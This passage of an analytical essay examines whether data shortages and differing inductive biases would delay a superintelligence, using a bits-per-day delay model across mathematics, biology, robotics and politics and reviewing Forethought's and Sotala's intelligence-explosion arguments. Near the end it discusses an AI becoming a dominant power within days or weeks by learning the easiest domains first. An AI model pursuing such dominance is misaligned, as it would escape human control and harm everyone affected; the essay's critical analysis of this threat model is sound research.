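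General-purpose language models haven't made specialised designs obsolete either. Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, reviewed 186 papers on nine kinds of data, including tables, time series and protein structures, and found no evidence of general replacement. Researchers working on proteins, tables and chemistry had separately tried representing their data as language, found that this lost too much structure, and restored it. In one study of three well-known forecasting systems, predictions were as good or better without the language model. Language models competed well when there were very few examples. Rezaee chose the papers alone, so another reviewer might have chosen different ones.

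These results may be compatible with Sutton's. The rules that chess researchers programmed only approximated good play, so a method with enough computation could improve on them. But more data cannot improve on the rule that when a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate with it, because that rule is exactly true.

### Changing the learning method

A superintelligence wouldn't have to keep the learning method it started with. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that learning algorithms carry over between domains much better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm mastered both games. Similarly, the human brain evolved on the savannah but can learn string theory. An AI that designed a very efficient learning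 algorithm inside a data centre could therefore probably use it elsewhere. Two systems with different starting points might arrive at equally good algorithms.

Neural networks pass numbers through fixed curves called activation functions. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual curves in a transformer with adjustable ones and tuned them to a task. They then froze the tuned curves and used them in new networks trained from scratch. On two arithmetic tasks, the new networks learned two to three times as fast as standard ones. But little of the benefit carried over to other tasks, except closely related ones such as addition with the digits reversed, and many of the tuned designs did worse than a standard transformer.

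The follow-up study, *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), trained more than 6,000 small networks on web text, stories, computer code and school mathematics. Curves tuned on ordinary language generally improved learning on code as well, and did about as well as the standard curves on mathematics. Curves tuned on mathematics made networks worse at language and code. The two curves consist of only 128 numbers, or about 2,000 bits at 16 bits each, so a difference that takes few bits to describe can noticeably affect learning. Nobody knows whether the effect persists in much larger models.

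An AI that improved its learning method wherever it could measure progress fastest might therefore become better at mathematics and worse at other things. To avoid this, Forethought proposes developing the method on some digital tasks and then testing it on very different ones, including a few from the real world. The curves tuned on language transferred fairly widely, which gives this approach some support. But someone has to choose which tasks are similar enough to learn from, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* shows that the no-free-lunch theorems apply to this choice too, so success on past problems can't by itself determine which tasks to choose.

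### A simple model of delay

How long a difference in priors delays a learner depends on how quickly the domain supplies evidence. Suppose one learner starts K bits behind another, and the domain yields r bits a day of evidence favouring the truth over its rivals. By the same reasoning as for the coin waiting times, the learner who starts behind reaches any given level of confidence K/r days later. If K is 1,000, the delay is about a minute and a half at a million bits a day, and nearly three years at one bit a day.

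The sources of evidence in the next table are invented, and each yes-or-no result counts as one bit. Some results would yield more, but most would yield much less.

| Source of evidence | Bits a day | Delay if K is 1,000 | Delay if K is 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten software tests a second | 864,000 | 100 seconds | 28 hours |
| A robot that tries to grasp something every ten seconds | 8,640 | 2.8 hours | 116 days |
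| 96 cell cultures a week | 14 | 10 weeks | 200 years |
| 100 elections a year | 0.27 | 10 years | 10,000 years |

The model fails if the slower learner doesn't include the truth among its hypotheses or lacks the computing power to use its evidence. It also fails if that learner needs a constant multiple of the other's data, because the delay then grows with the amount of data the task requires, and for the molecule networks the multiple grows too.

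### Mathematics and programming

A computer can check a formal proof in seconds, and tests show at once whether code gives the expected answers. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala argues that an AI could master mathematics and software security largely without outside interaction, apart from searching for relevant material. The third premise is strongest in these domains. At the rate in the table, even a learner a million bits behind would be delayed by little more than a day.

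However, the rate depends on the learner as well as the domain. A test yields a full bit on average only if the learner has about an even chance of passing. Suppose its chance of solving a hard problem is one in a million. It can predict the result of almost every attempt, so each attempt yields only about 0.00002 bits on average. At ten attempts a second, it gets about 18 bits a day instead of 864,000, and the delay for a K of 1,000 grows from 100 seconds to nearly eight weeks. A stronger learner would solve more problems and so get more evidence from the same computer. The weaker one could partly catch up by starting with easier problems, if it can learn from them what the hard ones require.

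Even school mathematics may be too broad to treat as one domain. Teney and colleagues tested 56 types of question, such as working out times of day or evaluating a formula. Tuned curves raised accuracy by 1.3% in networks that learned all the types together, but by 3.5% to 7.5% in networks that each learned only one type.

Feedback is also slow for some of the most valuable work. It can take years to find out whether a theorem was worth proving or whether a large program is easy to maintain. Forethought notes that AI companies have plenty of data on coding but much less data that shows good research taste.

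### Laboratory biology and robotics

Biological experiments take time that a learner can't eliminate by reasoning. A cell culture may need days to grow, and a study of how long mice live takes two or three years. A superintelligence could run many experiments at once, but each would still take just as long. A thousand sets of 96 week-long cultures would supply 96,000 results a week, but none before the end of the first week.

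When each experiment depends on the result of the last, the number of rounds matters more than the number of bits. A learner that needs ten rounds will finish five weeks later than one that needs five if each round takes a week, and ten years later if each takes two years. Learners differ in how they choose informative experiments, so the slower ones could face long delays in biology.

Parts of biology avoid the problem. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, had many known structures to learn from. In *Epistemic Compression*, Lukas (2026) attributes its success to physical laws that don't change. But a large dataset may contain little relevant evidence. Lukas describes hundreds of AI tools built to detect COVID-19, few of which worked well on new patients. Some had learned to recognise hospital tags or the word "portable" on an X-ray instead of signs of disease.

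In robotics, the rate at which results arrive depends on how long the task takes. A robot that drops a cup can try again within seconds. If a task takes an hour and the result is known only at the end, one robot gets at most 24 results a day, and the delay for a K of 1,000 is about six weeks. A hundred robots working in parallel would cut that delay to ten hours, at the cost of buying, supervising and repairing them.

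Recordings of people could also help. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras, an AI would have 300 years of experience within four months. That would be more than enough to learn how people usually do the job, but it would help less with actions that nobody in the recordings tried, including any that depend on how a robot's hands differ from a person's.

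### Human psychology and politics

Sotala uses research on human expertise to explain why experience doesn't always produce skill. In 1992, the psychologist James Shanteau listed occupations whose experts perform well, such as weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants, and others whose experts perform badly, such as clinical psychologists, parole officers, intelligence analysts and stockbrokers. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon find out whether they were right, while intelligence analysts face a new question each time and may never learn the answer.

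Learners need a predictable domain as well as fast feedback. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that it deserves trust only where cues and outcomes have stable relationships. They considered long-term political forecasting impossible because experts with years of training had done no better at it than newspaper readers. If they were right, differences between learners wouldn't matter for that task, because no learner could do it.

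Sotala doubts that the limits on human experts are permanent. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had good theories. In a later tournament on forecasting political events, the best participants were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. Sotala adds that a superintelligence could test its predictions against the huge record of human conversation online without talking to anyone.

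Those records would give it far more evidence about ordinary behaviour than any psychologist has. They contain much less about how people would respond to something new, such as an unfamiliar law or a conversation with the superintelligence. A learner could try an approach and see what happens, but a government usually can't repeat the same month with a different policy to compare the results.

People also change, so old evidence loses value. Lukas defines the half-life of data as the time a model takes to lose half its initial advantage over a crude baseline. The essay's rough estimates are a few years for predicting deaths in intensive care, where treatment guidelines change, and less than a year for detecting fraud, where criminals adapt.

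Suppose that, in the simple model, evidence arrives at one bit a day and loses half its value each year. The learner's total evidence then never exceeds about 530 bits, so a learner that starts 1,000 bits behind never catches up. With a half-life of three years, it catches up after four years and four months, compared with two years and nine months if evidence kept its full value.

Lukas argues that Sutton's lesson holds only where the rules are stable, and that simple models often win in medicine, finance and policy. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. In the intensive-care example, the score measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A neural network scored 0.954 on its training data and 0.760 on later patients, while a simple formula stayed between 0.716 and 0.739. The network's lowest score was 0.740, so it ranked patients at least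 as well as the formula, but Lukas counts the example as a win for the formula because the formula's score was steadier.

### Transfer and simulation

Knowledge from other domains can lower K and so shorten the delay. If textbooks supplied 900 of the 1,000 missing bits, the delay at one bit a day would fall from nearly three years to 100 days. Unsuitable knowledge can raise K, as it did for the networks that were biased toward small remainders when the actual remainders were larger. How much a learner gains from a textbook also depends on how well it applies old knowledge to new problems, which is part of its inductive bias.

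Simulation can raise r, and it works best when someone already knows the rules. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, surpassed in days what humans had learned about the game over centuries. *Limits to Learning*, an essay on why data limit any intelligence, argues that self-play gave the program virtually unlimited data, which the real world doesn't offer. It points out that even the engineers who sent people to the Moon needed a budget that allowed rockets to fail.

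Molecular forces fall in between. Researchers know the equations well enough to calculate training examples without a laboratory, though the calculations take a lot of computation. Nobody has such equations for human behaviour. Sotala accepts that an AI can simulate people only as well as it already understands them, and that it needs outside data to find its mistakes. Bob has the same problem with his coin. He could simulate a million tosses before seeing a real one, but about 10% would land heads because the simulation would use the probability he already believes.

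### Would a shortage of data stop an intelligence explosion?

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would improve AI faster and faster. Forethought asks whether a lack of data could prevent one and distinguishes three kinds of shortage. A developer may need more data of a kind it already has (quantity), better examples of the same skills (quality), or examples of skills missing from its data (coverage).

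Forethought expects scaling to improve AI until it matches people at AI research. It expects a software intelligence explosion inside a data centre to follow, after which AI would learn the jobs in the rest of the economy. Data shortages might significantly delay the scaling phase, because generalisation still seems limited and developers may need examples of most parts of a researcher's work.

Forethought doesn't expect a shortage of data during the explosion, since better software achieves more with the same data and researchers can reuse those data in many experiments. It does expect gaps in what the data cover to slow progress. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of human-written explanations and programs, but there would be none for a technique an AI had just invented. Data quality would also become harder to improve once AI surpassed the best human experts, because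 people could no longer supply better examples. Forethought would be surprised if these problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

It argues that they wouldn't stop progress from accelerating, because they make every step harder by roughly the same proportion. If successive steps would have taken eight, four, two and one months, and each now takes 50% longer, they take twelve, six, three and one and a half. This depends on the delay being proportional. If each step instead needed an additional three-month experiment, the steps would take eleven, seven, five and four months, and no later step could take less than three. A proportional delay seems plausible for software, where faster AI can speed up much of the work, but less so for research that has to wait for cells to grow.

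Forethought expects AI to learn from data at least as efficiently as people do by the end of the explosion, and to automate most work in competitive industries within a year after that. It is less certain whether companies will share the data that give them a competitive edge. The forecast relies on learning methods that don't yet exist, and Forethought is unsure whether training from scratch will reach human efficiency. Matching people would also help little in occupations where, according to Shanteau, human experts perform badly.

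Sotala concludes that an AI could plausibly become a dominant power within days or weeks. He bases this partly on finding no firm lower limit on the time it would need, which is weaker support than evidence that it could happen that fast. He also suggests that the AI could focus on the easiest domains to learn, such as mathematics and software, and might gain enough capability from those alone. If so, it could become powerful before it had learned much biology. Predicting when it would master biology would still require knowing how it learns and how long the experiments take.
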